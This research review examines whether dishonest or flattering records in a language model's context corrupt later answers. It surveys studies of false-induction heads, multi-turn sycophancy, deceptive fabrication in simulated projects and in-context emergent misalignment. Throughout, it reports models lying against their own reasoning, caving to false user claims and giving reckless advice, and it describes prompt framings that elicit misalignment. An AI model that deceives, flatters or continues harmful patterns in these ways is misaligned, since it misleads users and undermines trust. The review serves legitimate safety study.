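Language models such as GPT and Llama are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and others called MLPs process it. Researchers can switch off individual components to see how the output changes, a method called ablation.

The simplest known copying mechanism is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose that a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches another "Ms". The copying takes two steps:

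1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer marks "Okafor" with the information that "Ms" came just before it.
2. At the second "Ms", the induction head looks for a token marked in this way, finds "Okafor" and makes it more likely to come next.

This mechanism copies text whether or not it is true. If an earlier answer gave Lima as the capital of Italy, an induction head could supply "Lima" when the question came up again. But this copying can't explain a new lie about Egypt, because the context contains no earlier answer about Egypt. Producing that lie would take a more abstract kind of copying.

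### How false examples change the computation

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for such a mechanism by giving models false examples of sorting tasks, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative, or a news article as sport or business. They swapped the labels consistently in the false examples, so all the sports articles might be labelled "business". They tested eleven models on fourteen tasks and compared up to 40 false examples with the same number of true ones.

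GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 true ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that fit the pattern, so it was not merely confused.

Halawi and colleagues then read out the answer the model would give if it stopped partway through its layers. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. After what they call the critical layer, accuracy rose with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this change happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two tasks.

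To find out which components were responsible, they switched off different parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Parts switched off | Accuracy after true examples | Accuracy after false examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Late MLPs | 65.8% | 38.0% |
| Late attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| All late layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Removing the late attention heads helped about as much as removing the late layers altogether, so the heads cause most of the late layers' harm to accuracy. This is the best evidence that a model can be more accurate in its middle layers than in its final answer. The evidence is partial, because removing the late layers recovered just over a third of the lost accuracy. The effect was also weaker in other models, and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX the gain was less than one point. Some models did better without their late layers even after true examples,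 so the decline isn't specific to false ones.

The researchers next identified heads they call false induction heads. In one toy task, earlier examples had labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reached "beet", one head attended to the labels of those other vegetables and made "sport" more likely. This is more general than copying the answer to an identical question, because the head has to treat a beet as the same kind of thing as a tomato.

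Switching off five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the fourteen tasks. Accuracy after true examples fell by only 1.3 points. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the five heads using only the toy task, so the same few heads evidently contribute to false answers on many subjects. But more than 60% of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must matter too.

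Halawi and colleagues also tested records that mixed true and false answers. When half of the 40 examples were false, GPT-J lost 12 points of accuracy instead of 28, and the results moved smoothly between the two extremes as the false share went from 20% to 80%. If the model were choosing between a speaker who is always honest and one who is always dishonest, the results would probably have changed suddenly at some share. The smooth change looks more like the model is estimating how often the source is wrong, and so treating it as an occasional liar rather than a habitual one. Switching off the five heads also closed less of the gap with mixed records, about 15%.

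To test whether the model was simply treating the swapped labels as a new code in which "sport" means vegetable, the researchers replaced the film-review labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". When they stopped the model's computation early after false examples, its accuracy was better than chance with the real words but not with the letters. The real meaning of the labels therefore affected the computation, even though the examples contradicted it.

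### Copying a rule, and the cost of stopping it

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found attention heads that pass on a rule instead of a word. They showed models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. All six models they tested could learn to give answers that were one too high, and the better ones were nearly perfect after eight examples. They made sure the required answer had not appeared earlier, so the models couldn't copy it.

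In Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, they traced the behaviour to three groups of heads. Their interpretation is as follows:

1. In its early layers, the model works out the ordinary sum, say 2 for 1+1. When it then reads "3", one group of heads registers the discrepancy.
2. At the new sum, a second group, which they call function induction heads, retrieves the discrepancies and supplies the rule "add one".
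3. A third group, in the last two layers, combines this with the ordinary sum.

To test the explanation, researchers replaced the output of six function induction heads with the output those heads produce when the examples are correct sums. The model, which had given the altered answer 86% of the time, now gave the correct sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

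A model that continues a record of lies might well work this way, computing the true answer and then applying a learned change to it. Ye and colleagues hypothesise that sycophancy could have a similar structure, with the context supplying a function that modifies what the model would otherwise say. However, "add one" is a much simpler rule than "say something false but plausible", which allows more than one answer.

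These heads also help with legitimate tasks, so switching them off permanently would have drawbacks. The same six heads helped Gemma solve a simple cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and add numbers in base 8, where 13+35 makes 50. When the researchers disabled them, Gemma became less accurate on the cipher and went back to adding in base 10. A model without such heads might resist false arithmetic but fail to follow an unusual rule that a user has a good reason to set.

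Halawi and colleagues reported that disabling their five heads did almost no harm, but they tested this on tasks with correct labels. Such tasks don't require a model to contradict what it has already learned, so they would not reveal damage to its ability to do so.

### Larger models and open questions

Experiments on a much larger model confirm that enough examples can overcome what a model learned in training. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model in early 2024, financial news with the labels rotated, so that negative became neutral, neutral became positive and positive became negative. The model did poorly at giving the rotated labels after a few examples, but with many more (the test went up to about two thousand) it did nearly as well as with the normal labels.

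The model's confidence in its answers first fell and then rose sharply. This is roughly what the inference account predicts, since confidence should be lowest when two explanations of the context are about equally probable. Agarwal and colleagues mention another possible reason for the initial drop, which is that a few examples can lead a model to apply the wrong skill.

They also found that examples can help without teaching the model anything new. On competition mathematics, listing problems without solutions in the context helped at least as much as listing the same problems with human-written solutions. The problems presumably helped the model identify which of its existing abilities to use. If that also holds for dishonesty, a record of lies doesn't have to show a model how to lie, only that another lie should come next.

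A model that fabricates after a long dishonest record may not be imitating that record. When Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini many example news summaries, it sometimes invented dates and times, although the examples contained none.

None of these experiments shows the whole process in a current chat model. The models Halawi and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 20 billion parameters. Three of them had some instruction training and behaved the same way, but that training was far lighter than what OpenAI or Anthropic use today. It is unknown whether a current model, asked a factual question after two hundred lies, has the true answer in its middle layers and loses it later. Outside researchers can't easily check this on the leading commercial models because they have no access to the activations, but they could test a recent open model with strong honesty training.

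Such a test could also compare the copying and inference explanations by changing the subject. Suppose all the lies in the record are about geography and the next question is about chemistry. Heads that copy labels from similar items would have little to copy, so the model should answer truthfully. But if the model has inferred that the speaker is dishonest, it should lie about chemistry too.

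## Do earlier wrong or flattering answers make the next answer worse?

Earlier wrong answers do make the next answer worse, even in ordinary conversations without an attacker. The clearest measurements come from users repeating a question the assistant got wrong, which is also the case where attention heads that copy earlier text can most easily reproduce the wrong answer. It is harder to show that one flattering answer leads to another, because in most tests the user presses for agreement throughout.

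### Mistakes that nobody corrects

People who use a model to fix code often see it offer the same broken fix several times, then solve the problem at once in a fresh conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ten models across ten tasks. In some conversations, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is ..."). In others, the assistant appeared to have given the wrong answer in earlier turns, and the user asked again. The user never said the answer was wrong, because real users often can't tell.

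The researchers prefilled the assistant's earlier turns. For coding and mathematics, they generally used the model's own most common mistake. For multiple-choice questions, they picked a wrong option at random. The table gives average results for three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Planted in the assistant's earlier turns | Suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|
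| Coding: fall in accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Geometry problems: fall in accuracy | 37% | 39% |
| Controversial claims: answers that switched sides | 28% | 18% |

The coding test used only problems that each model had already failed once, so the effect on easy code may well be smaller.

The models did worse the more times a wrong answer was repeated. The researchers tested three small open models, with two to four billion parameters, by repeating the wrong answer one to five times. Averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models' performance fell by 10% to 42% after one mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. The paper's summary gives the extra loss as "14+%", which appears to be the gap between the two lower figures. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than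 its exact size.

The models were mostly copying. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, Nam and colleagues counted how many of a model's wrong choices matched the planted wrong answer. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. The seven open models matched it between 45% and 87% of the time after two repeats, and between 75% and 99% after ten. They also became more certain, as measured by the entropy of their answers, which is 0 bits if a model gives the same answer every time and 2 bits if its answers are spread evenly over the four options. Over 50 attempts, the entropy of Llama 3.2 3B's answers was 1.3 bits without a planted answer and 0.15 bits after ten repeats.

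Models also tend to repeat earlier answers that are correct. One coding problem asks whether a single swap can turn three shuffled letters into "abc". The researchers planted a clumsy but correct solution that lists all six orderings with the answer to each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced it exactly. On three of five such problems, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts after seeing a sample solution five times. So at least part of the effect of wrong answers comes from the model repeating what the assistant said before, whether or not it was correct.

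### Agreeing with its own earlier replies

The result on controversial claims is closer to flattery. Nam and colleagues took 56 claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their staff, and asked each model 50 times to answer yes or no. Without any planted answer, the models gave their less common answer less than 5% of the time. When the user favoured that answer, 18% of responses switched to it. When it was planted as the assistant's own answer in an earlier turn, 28% did.

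On the coding and geometry problems the reverse was true, and the user's suggestion did slightly more harm. This may be because a model has little to check an earlier reply against on a matter of opinion, so consistency counts for more. Consistency isn't bad in itself, and a person who argued for a claim a minute ago will usually go on arguing for it. But if an assistant has called a weak business plan brilliant, the same tendency may push its next reply towards praise even after the user has stopped seeking it.

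Some evidence suggests that flattery persists once it starts. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested older models with escalating chains of rebuttals and found that sycophantic behaviour persisted 78.5% of the time. But because the rebuttals also continued, a model that gave in at the second challenge and again at the third might have been following its own earlier reply or simply yielding to the pressure each time.

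### Users who keep pushing

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a widely used test of this kind of pressure, in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. It measures how many of five turns a model lasts before it abandons the position it should hold. In the debate version, the researchers assign the model a side, and the user repeats the same disagreement every turn without giving an argument. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, lasted 0.83 turns on average and kept switching sides, while the 72-billion-parameter version lasted 4.90. Size helped much less when the user's question contained a false assumption about the world. The larger Qwen model lasted 2.35 turns on those questions, and the best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-r1, lasted 3.21.

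*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* offers a cleaner comparison between one round of pressure and several.

For this 2026 paper, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model still answered correctly after they swapped the options, which showed that it knew the answers. All three models they tested were more sycophantic after the user expressed a wrong opinion for several rounds than after a single round.

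Tests like these also don't check whether a model changes its position when it should. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never gives a valid reason to change position. A model that never changed its mind would therefore get a perfect score.

Five turns are also too few. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran conversations of up to 25 turns with a simulated user who is sincere, persistent and wrong. Another model plays this user and writes each challenge in response to the last reply. The researchers counted a collapse only when the model asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. The table shows, for each commercial model, the share of 100 questions with false assumptions on which it had collapsed.

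| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 65% |

These are poor results for models released in 2026, and lack of knowledge explains little of them, since the models started with the correct position on 92% to 98% of the questions. They did better on 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, where collapse rates after 25 turns ranged from 20% to 62%. The rates depend heavily on how the user is simulated. DeepSeek's rate at turn 5 was 50% with an adaptive user and 20% with SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged the replies, including its own, but a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample.

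The table's totals are cumulative and can only rise, so the rise doesn't show that honesty is wearing away. Claude Sonnet 5 was still holding out on 58 questions after turn 5 and collapsed on 20 of them in the next five turns. It was still holding out on 30 after turn 15 and collapsed on only four of them in the last ten turns. The other three models also collapsed at a lower rate just after turn 10 than just before it. Presumably each model collapsed first on the questions where it was least firm.

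Each conversation also ended at the first collapse, so the assistant's earlier turns contained corrections and partial concessions but no outright endorsement of the false claim. Tang and colleagues therefore measured how long a model with a mostly honest record resists a user, not how a dishonest record affects it. The partial concessions are the closest thing to earlier flattery, and they did not reliably predict a later collapse. This is some evidence against the idea that small concessions lead to larger ones, though a full endorsement might have a stronger effect.

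### Deception in long simulated projects

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies deception in a setting where no user has to push for a particular falsehood. One model works through 14 linked tasks for an invented start-up, from market research to a launch plan, while a second model supervises it and can send each piece of work back. Random events add pressure, ranging from mild (for example, part of a survey is missing) to critical (all the original research is lost). Afterwards a third model reads the whole history and marks the deceptive rounds, counting concealment and evasion as well as false claims.

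The share of deceptive rounds ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324, and outright falsification was the most common kind of deception. In a follow-up with two models, the rate rose as pressure increased from low to high. At the critical pressure level, GPT-4o's rate fell, apparently because the emergency led it to remind itself to be reliable.

The researchers also describe a "chain of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and ends up fabricating. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include the round number when it cited a document. Gemini kept omitting it, then claimed to have learned the requirement while still citing incorrectly. This resembles the coding agent that keeps reporting tests it never ran.

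But these chains come from case studies. The main results are averages over whole projects, so they don't establish that deception becomes more frequent in later rounds. Even if the rate did rise, the cause would be unclear, because later tasks depend on earlier ones and may be harder to do honestly.

Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4o deceived in 64% of rounds in this test but only 29% of the time on a shorter benchmark, and they take the gap as a sign of what short tests miss. The comparison is weak because the two tests differ in far more than length. Their better evidence is that an auditor that read the whole history found 7.1% more deceptive cases than one that read only the step after each event, partly because some misrepresentations came several turns after the event.

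### Length without lies

A long dishonest record can also cause trouble simply because it is long. Eliav (2026) tested the effect of length in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, using an invented reference book. The book describes thousands of fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so its facts could not have been in any model's training data. Five models answered questions about extracts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, although only two could process the longest.

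Some questions were about a fact that the book never gives. In 5,760 such tries, no model made one up. Others contained a false figure, such as a wrong width for a star, which the model was asked to confirm. Models agreed at most 8.3% of the time in any condition, or in five answers out of 60. Refusals increased instead. On the questions with false figures, Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of the time at the shortest length and 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens.

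The zero is less impressive than it looks because, as Eliav acknowledges, a model that refused every question would also score zero. Still, refusing to answer is a very different failure from lying. Recall was nearly perfect in all five models up to about 64,000 tokens. At a hundred tokens per exchange, 200 false answers take up only 20,000 tokens, so length alone would be unlikely to explain why a model started lying after such a record.

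Conversations may differ from reference books in this respect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares answers with and without earlier conversations in the context, using data from 38 people. Their real conversations made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout clearly more agreeable, but had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 5.1. Synthetic conversations also made Gemini and Llama more agreeable, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on information about a particular user. The synthetic conversations made GPT 5.1 less agreeable.

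The most relevant comparison comes from Prasad's *The Behavioral Ratchet*, which also hasn't been peer reviewed. Over 80,433 trials with six models, longer conversations made small models (roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters) more sycophantic but didn't change models with 24 billion or more. Prasad also varied whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreeing with the user or correcting them. According to Eliav's summary, this mattered substantially more than length. We'd expect this if earlier flattery encourages more flattery, and the result is worth replicating carefully on current models. Even so, very long contexts may weaken a model's safeguards whatever they contain.

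### Which of these answers are lies?

The pigeonholing results are mostly evidence of repeated error. A model that has seen the same wrong answer five times may have taken it as evidence, in which case it is mistaken rather than lying. Nam and colleagues expected planted errors to do the most harm on questions that a model found hard, but a model's original accuracy on a question was only weakly related to its accuracy afterwards. They also found that training on planted errors reduces the damage. Models got questions wrong that they could reliably answer in a fresh conversation. Some of those wrong answers could be lies in Wang and colleagues' sense, but nobody checked what the models represented as true at the time. The switches on controversial claims are even harder to call lies, because those claims have no agreed true answer.

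Many of the false reports in the simulated projects look like lies, because a model that claims to follow an instruction while breaking it has evidence of the violation in its own context. But the auditor judged the text of the reports, not what the model represented as true, so some of the 21% to 79% could be careless mistakes.

The evidence of dishonesty is stronger for sycophancy. When models in SYCON-Bench let a false assumption pass, Hong and colleagues asked them directly whether it was true. They correctly called it false 51% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 51% is weak evidence of dishonesty, but 75% suggests that models often went along with claims they could recognize as false.

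Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because some of the models they tested write out their reasoning before they reply. On the questions with false assumptions, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 83% of the collapses by Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half of those by Claude Sonnet 5. This doesn't prove that the models believed it, since a model could mention the correct position only to reject it. The evidence is much clearer in one conversation, where a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek explained that they detect metal electromagnetically, and still maintained this at turn 9. At turn 12 it agreed with the user, although in its reasoning it had identified agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, which it left out of the reply. The conversation ended there, so we don't know whether DeepSeek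 would have lied about the next thing the user asked.

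## When does bad conduct in the context spread to unrelated questions?

A few examples of bad advice about money can lead some models to give bad advice about loneliness, but only if the prompt presents the examples as behaviour to continue. The same text presented as documents has almost no effect. Whether bad conduct spreads matters because many dishonest records would concern a single subject. DeepSeek's false statement about traffic lights does limited harm if it affects only later answers about traffic lights, but much more if it also affects answers about medicine.

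Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means contrary to what the developers intended. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans. Nikita Afonin and colleagues later produced the effect using only examples in the context. But their prompts both contained harmful text and invited the model to continue it, so either the text or the invitation could have caused the effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by keeping the harmful text fixed and changing how they presented it. Most of their evidence concerns reckless advice rather than lies.

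### The same text, presented in two ways

The researchers used two subjects, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each subject, they drew ten separate sets of eight harmful answers and presented every set in two ways:

- As demonstrations, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, under headings for prompt and response. The text ended with a new question and an empty response for the model to fill in.
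- As documents, the same answers appeared word for word and in the same order, but as excerpts to consult, without the original questions.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then answered 64 other questions, many of them about wishes, philosophy or creative writing. It answered every question once for each combination of set and presentation, which gave 640 answers per presentation for each subject.

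Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total but counted as not misaligned, which makes the rates somewhat conservative. To check these scores, two people labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which presentation had produced them. They agreed with each other on 98% of the answers, and the model agreed with the final human labels on 97%. It missed about 15% of the answers that the humans considered misaligned but rarely flagged any others.

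| Subject of the eight answers | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The gap was 30 to 32 percentage points. It appeared in all ten sets for both subjects, but ranged from 11 to 44 points across sets, so its size depends heavily on the choice of examples. One question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family back home. After the documents, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning some basic phrases.

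Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so bad answers to those might not count as spreading to a new subject. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. The rates hardly fell, to 28.6% after finance demonstrations and 31.4% after sports demonstrations. But only 21 of the 35 questions showed an increase after finance demonstrations, and 22 after sports demonstrations.

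The size of the effect depends on which questions researchers ask. On 35 new questions from a collection designed to bring out bad traits, the rate of misbehavior was 51 to 68 percentage points higher after demonstrations than after documents in every format, and the rate after documents was usually zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of research on fine-tuned models, where the rates are sensitive to the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The 30% figure is best read as a comparison with the documents, not as an estimate of how often Gemini would misbehave in ordinary use.

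### False beliefs in place of reckless advice

The condition closest to dishonesty used false beliefs from TruthfulQA. Gemini gave misaligned answers 17.2% of the time after false-belief demonstrations and 0.8% of the time after the same claims presented as documents. This 16.4-point gap is about half the effect of the reckless advice, and it comes from a single set of examples rather than ten.

The judge scored the answers for misalignment in general, which could mean cruelty, recklessness or a wish for power as well as deception. The 17.2% could therefore include many lies or almost none, so this result doesn't show that lies lead to more lies. Domingues and colleagues' main criticism applies here too. When they compared eight models and 13 training sets, models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

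The examples weren't clearly lies either, because a person who repeats a common misconception usually believes it. On the inference account, this should make them weak evidence of bad character. Statements that the speaker obviously knew to be false, such as reports of tests that were never run, would be stronger evidence, so their effect might spread further, but Liu and colleagues did not try any.

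### What makes the model continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways. To find out which difference matters, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 responses to each.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with a new one to complete | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0% |
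| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as cases involving others | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format has no effect by itself, since the rate fell to zero when the examples were labeled as bad. Asking the model to continue the text raised the rate from 3.9% to 52.3% for the log, and from zero to 68% for the documents, higher than for the original demonstrations. Liu and colleagues use the term "continuation framing" for presenting text as conduct to continue rather than as evidence to consult.

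Asking the model to imitate an earlier style led to misaligned answers only when the earlier documents were harmful. The researchers made the same request after replacing the harmful documents with sensible ones on the same subjects, matched in length to within two words. On the 35 unrelated questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time after the harmful documents and never after the sensible ones, for both finance and sports. The length of the documents therefore doesn't explain the result.

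For false beliefs, the request raised the rate from 0.8% to 32.8%. A pasted log of falsehoods might therefore be fairly harmless when a user asks a model to check it, but much less so when the user asks the model to write more in the same manner.

### Whose words the model continues

The logs in that experiment were text inside a user's message. Liu and colleagues also put the same harmful answers into separate assistant and tool messages, as in a real conversation. They then either gave no special instruction or asked the model to continue the earlier pattern, style, attitude and decision rule. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 35 questions designed to bring out bad traits.

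| Model and subject | Assistant messages, no request | Assistant messages, with request | Tool messages, no request | Tool messages, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the bad conduct about equally often whether it came from the assistant or from a tool. Grok continued it mainly when it came from the assistant. When asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended immediate execution for every crime if the earlier bad conduct was in assistant messages. If it was in tool messages, Grok declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation. Whether some models imitate a text evidently depends on where it came from.

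The difference between Grok's two columns is large in both subjects, but it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The judge also seems to have undercounted Gemini's misaligned answers. A human rater checked 11 of Gemini's answers to the request and called all of them misaligned, while the judge had flagged only two. Gemini's true rates may therefore be well above 50%.

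The columns without a request are the most relevant to ordinary dishonest records. When eight reckless answers appeared in Gemini's own earlier turns, it gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time, compared with more than 50% on the same questions when demonstrations appeared inside a single user message. This is probably because a list of worked examples ending in a blank is a familiar way to ask a model to continue the pattern, whereas a conversation history only records what has happened. This evidence suggests that eight false test reports from a coding agent would be unlikely to make its answers on unrelated subjects misaligned.

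Dishonest answers in the context could corrupt a model's next test report. Nam and colleagues found that errors planted in the assistant's earlier turns had large effects, but those errors answered the same question the user then asked again. Copying an answer and adopting a general habit of bad conduct may well have different causes, so a model could do one without the other.

### The models that did not follow

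Most of the models tested did not show the effect. Liu and colleagues ran a small screening test on several commercial models and larger tests on those that seemed susceptible. The table shows the rates after demonstrations. The rates after documents were at or near zero throughout.

| Model | Finance | False beliefs | Answers per figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 128 |
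| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros are good evidence that these three models are much less susceptible than Gemini, whose rate in the same small finance test was 40.6%. They don't rule out a weak effect. If a model's true rate were 6.2%, like Kimi's for false beliefs, and its answers were independent, it would still have a 13% chance of giving no misaligned answers out of 32. At a rate like Grok's in finance, that chance would be about 2.5%.

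The researchers also tested fixed versions of open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. None showed a consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off had the highest rates of misaligned answers, at 9.6% with demonstrations and 7.7% with documents after 128 sports examples. Most of the open models refused to answer or became incoherent. Neither response counts as misaligned, but a model that becomes incoherent after a long bad record hasn't usefully resisted it.

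It is unclear why Gemini is so much more susceptible. Size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also leading commercial models. They may have had more training against this sort of prompt, or Gemini may have had more training in following examples. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a test on later models. Google can change the model behind a commercial name, so an exact replication may no longer be possible.

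### Why more examples weakened the effect

Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2 to 64 and did not find that more examples made Gemini more likely to misbehave. An increase would be expected if the spread of bad conduct followed the many-shot power law. The percentages below exclude incoherent answers.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
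| Risky finance | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

For finance, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and then weakened as Gemini refused more often. A simple power law can't produce this curve. With a positive exponent, the negative log-likelihood can only fall as examples are added, and the floor only limits how far it falls. If we treat the misalignment rate as a probability, the drop from 40.6% to 7.8% over 62 added examples raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.90 to 2.55 nats, an increase of 1.65.

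The false-belief curve is less conclusive. It rises between two and four examples and then stays roughly flat up to 32. A power law with a high floor could fit that shape. The later dip is too small to interpret because each figure is based on about 64 answers.

The comparison with the power law is also indirect. Anil and colleagues fitted their law to the probability of particular bad answers, mostly of the same kind as the examples, while Liu and colleagues counted freely written answers on other subjects. Because this experiment used only one set of examples, the decline could come from the particular examples added or from the longer prompt, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute it to the number of examples itself.

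A plausible explanation is that added examples make the pattern clearer but also make the prompt more obviously harmful, which triggers refusals. If so, the power law could still describe the first effect while the refusals hide it. Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was still rising at 205 examples, but it was an older model, and the final questions asked for harmful material outright.

Experiments with harmless examples fit this explanation. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) filled the context with true and innocuous biographical facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace, phrased as the assistant's answers about itself. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, identified itself as Hitler half the time. As the model took on this identity, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about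 92 to about 53 out of 100. The share of answers that identified the model as Hitler rose sharply and then levelled off, in an S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted well. No single fact gave the model a reason to refuse, and the effect did not fade as the researchers added more.

The damage was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, where Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. The Hitler facts affected GPT-4.1 less than Llama, but examples based on the film character the Terminator affected it much more. After a single example, it adopted the evil version of the character about 44% of the time. Susceptibility therefore depends on the character as well as the model.

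Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no such effect, even with as many as 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a coherent character whom the model knows well from its training text. Liars and swindlers are surely familiar characters, but a list of wrong capital cities might not point to one. If the model treats the list as a badly answered quiz, it may give wrong answers only about geography.

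A long record of small lies could be more dangerous than one of reckless advice, because plausible lies look innocent and may not trigger refusals. The flat false-belief curve is consistent with this but is weak evidence.

The same experiments show that the effect can depend on formatting. When Berczi and colleagues put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from a normal assistant, Llama took on the persona almost every time for tagged questions but answered untagged ones more as it usually would. Swapping the tags reversed the result. A dishonest record might also affect only questions that share its format, in which case a test in a different format would miss the dishonesty.

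### Is the model only following instructions?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain their main results. They found that models were reckless after reckless text and sensible after sensible text, which is how a model that follows instructions would behave if a user asked it to keep the text's attitude and decision rule.

Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the financial examples with a short description of a misaligned character, Gemini gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time, even without a record to imitate. The rate fell to zero when they added a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence, as we'd expect if the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

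Obedience is a less natural explanation for the original demonstrations because they contained no explicit request. Grok also ignored the request when the text came from a tool. But neither result rules out obedience. Worked examples with a blank to fill in are an implicit request. Developers also train models to distrust instructions found in tool output, which might make a model reluctant to imitate that output as well. Obedience probably best explains the very high rates after explicit requests. It is more plausible that the model inferred a bad character from the demonstrations than from the explicit requests.

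The researchers also examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model gave misaligned answers 20.3% of the time when asked to continue harmful financial text and never without the request. They found a pattern of activity that appeared when harmful content and the request occurred together. Suppressing this pattern lowered the rate to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes worked as well, and strengthening the original pattern did not make the model more misaligned, so there is no good evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour.

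### Similar results from fine-tuning

How harmful text is presented also matters when it is in the training data instead of the context. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Models trained on the rewritten versions showed on average 52.5% less broad misalignment than models trained on the originals.

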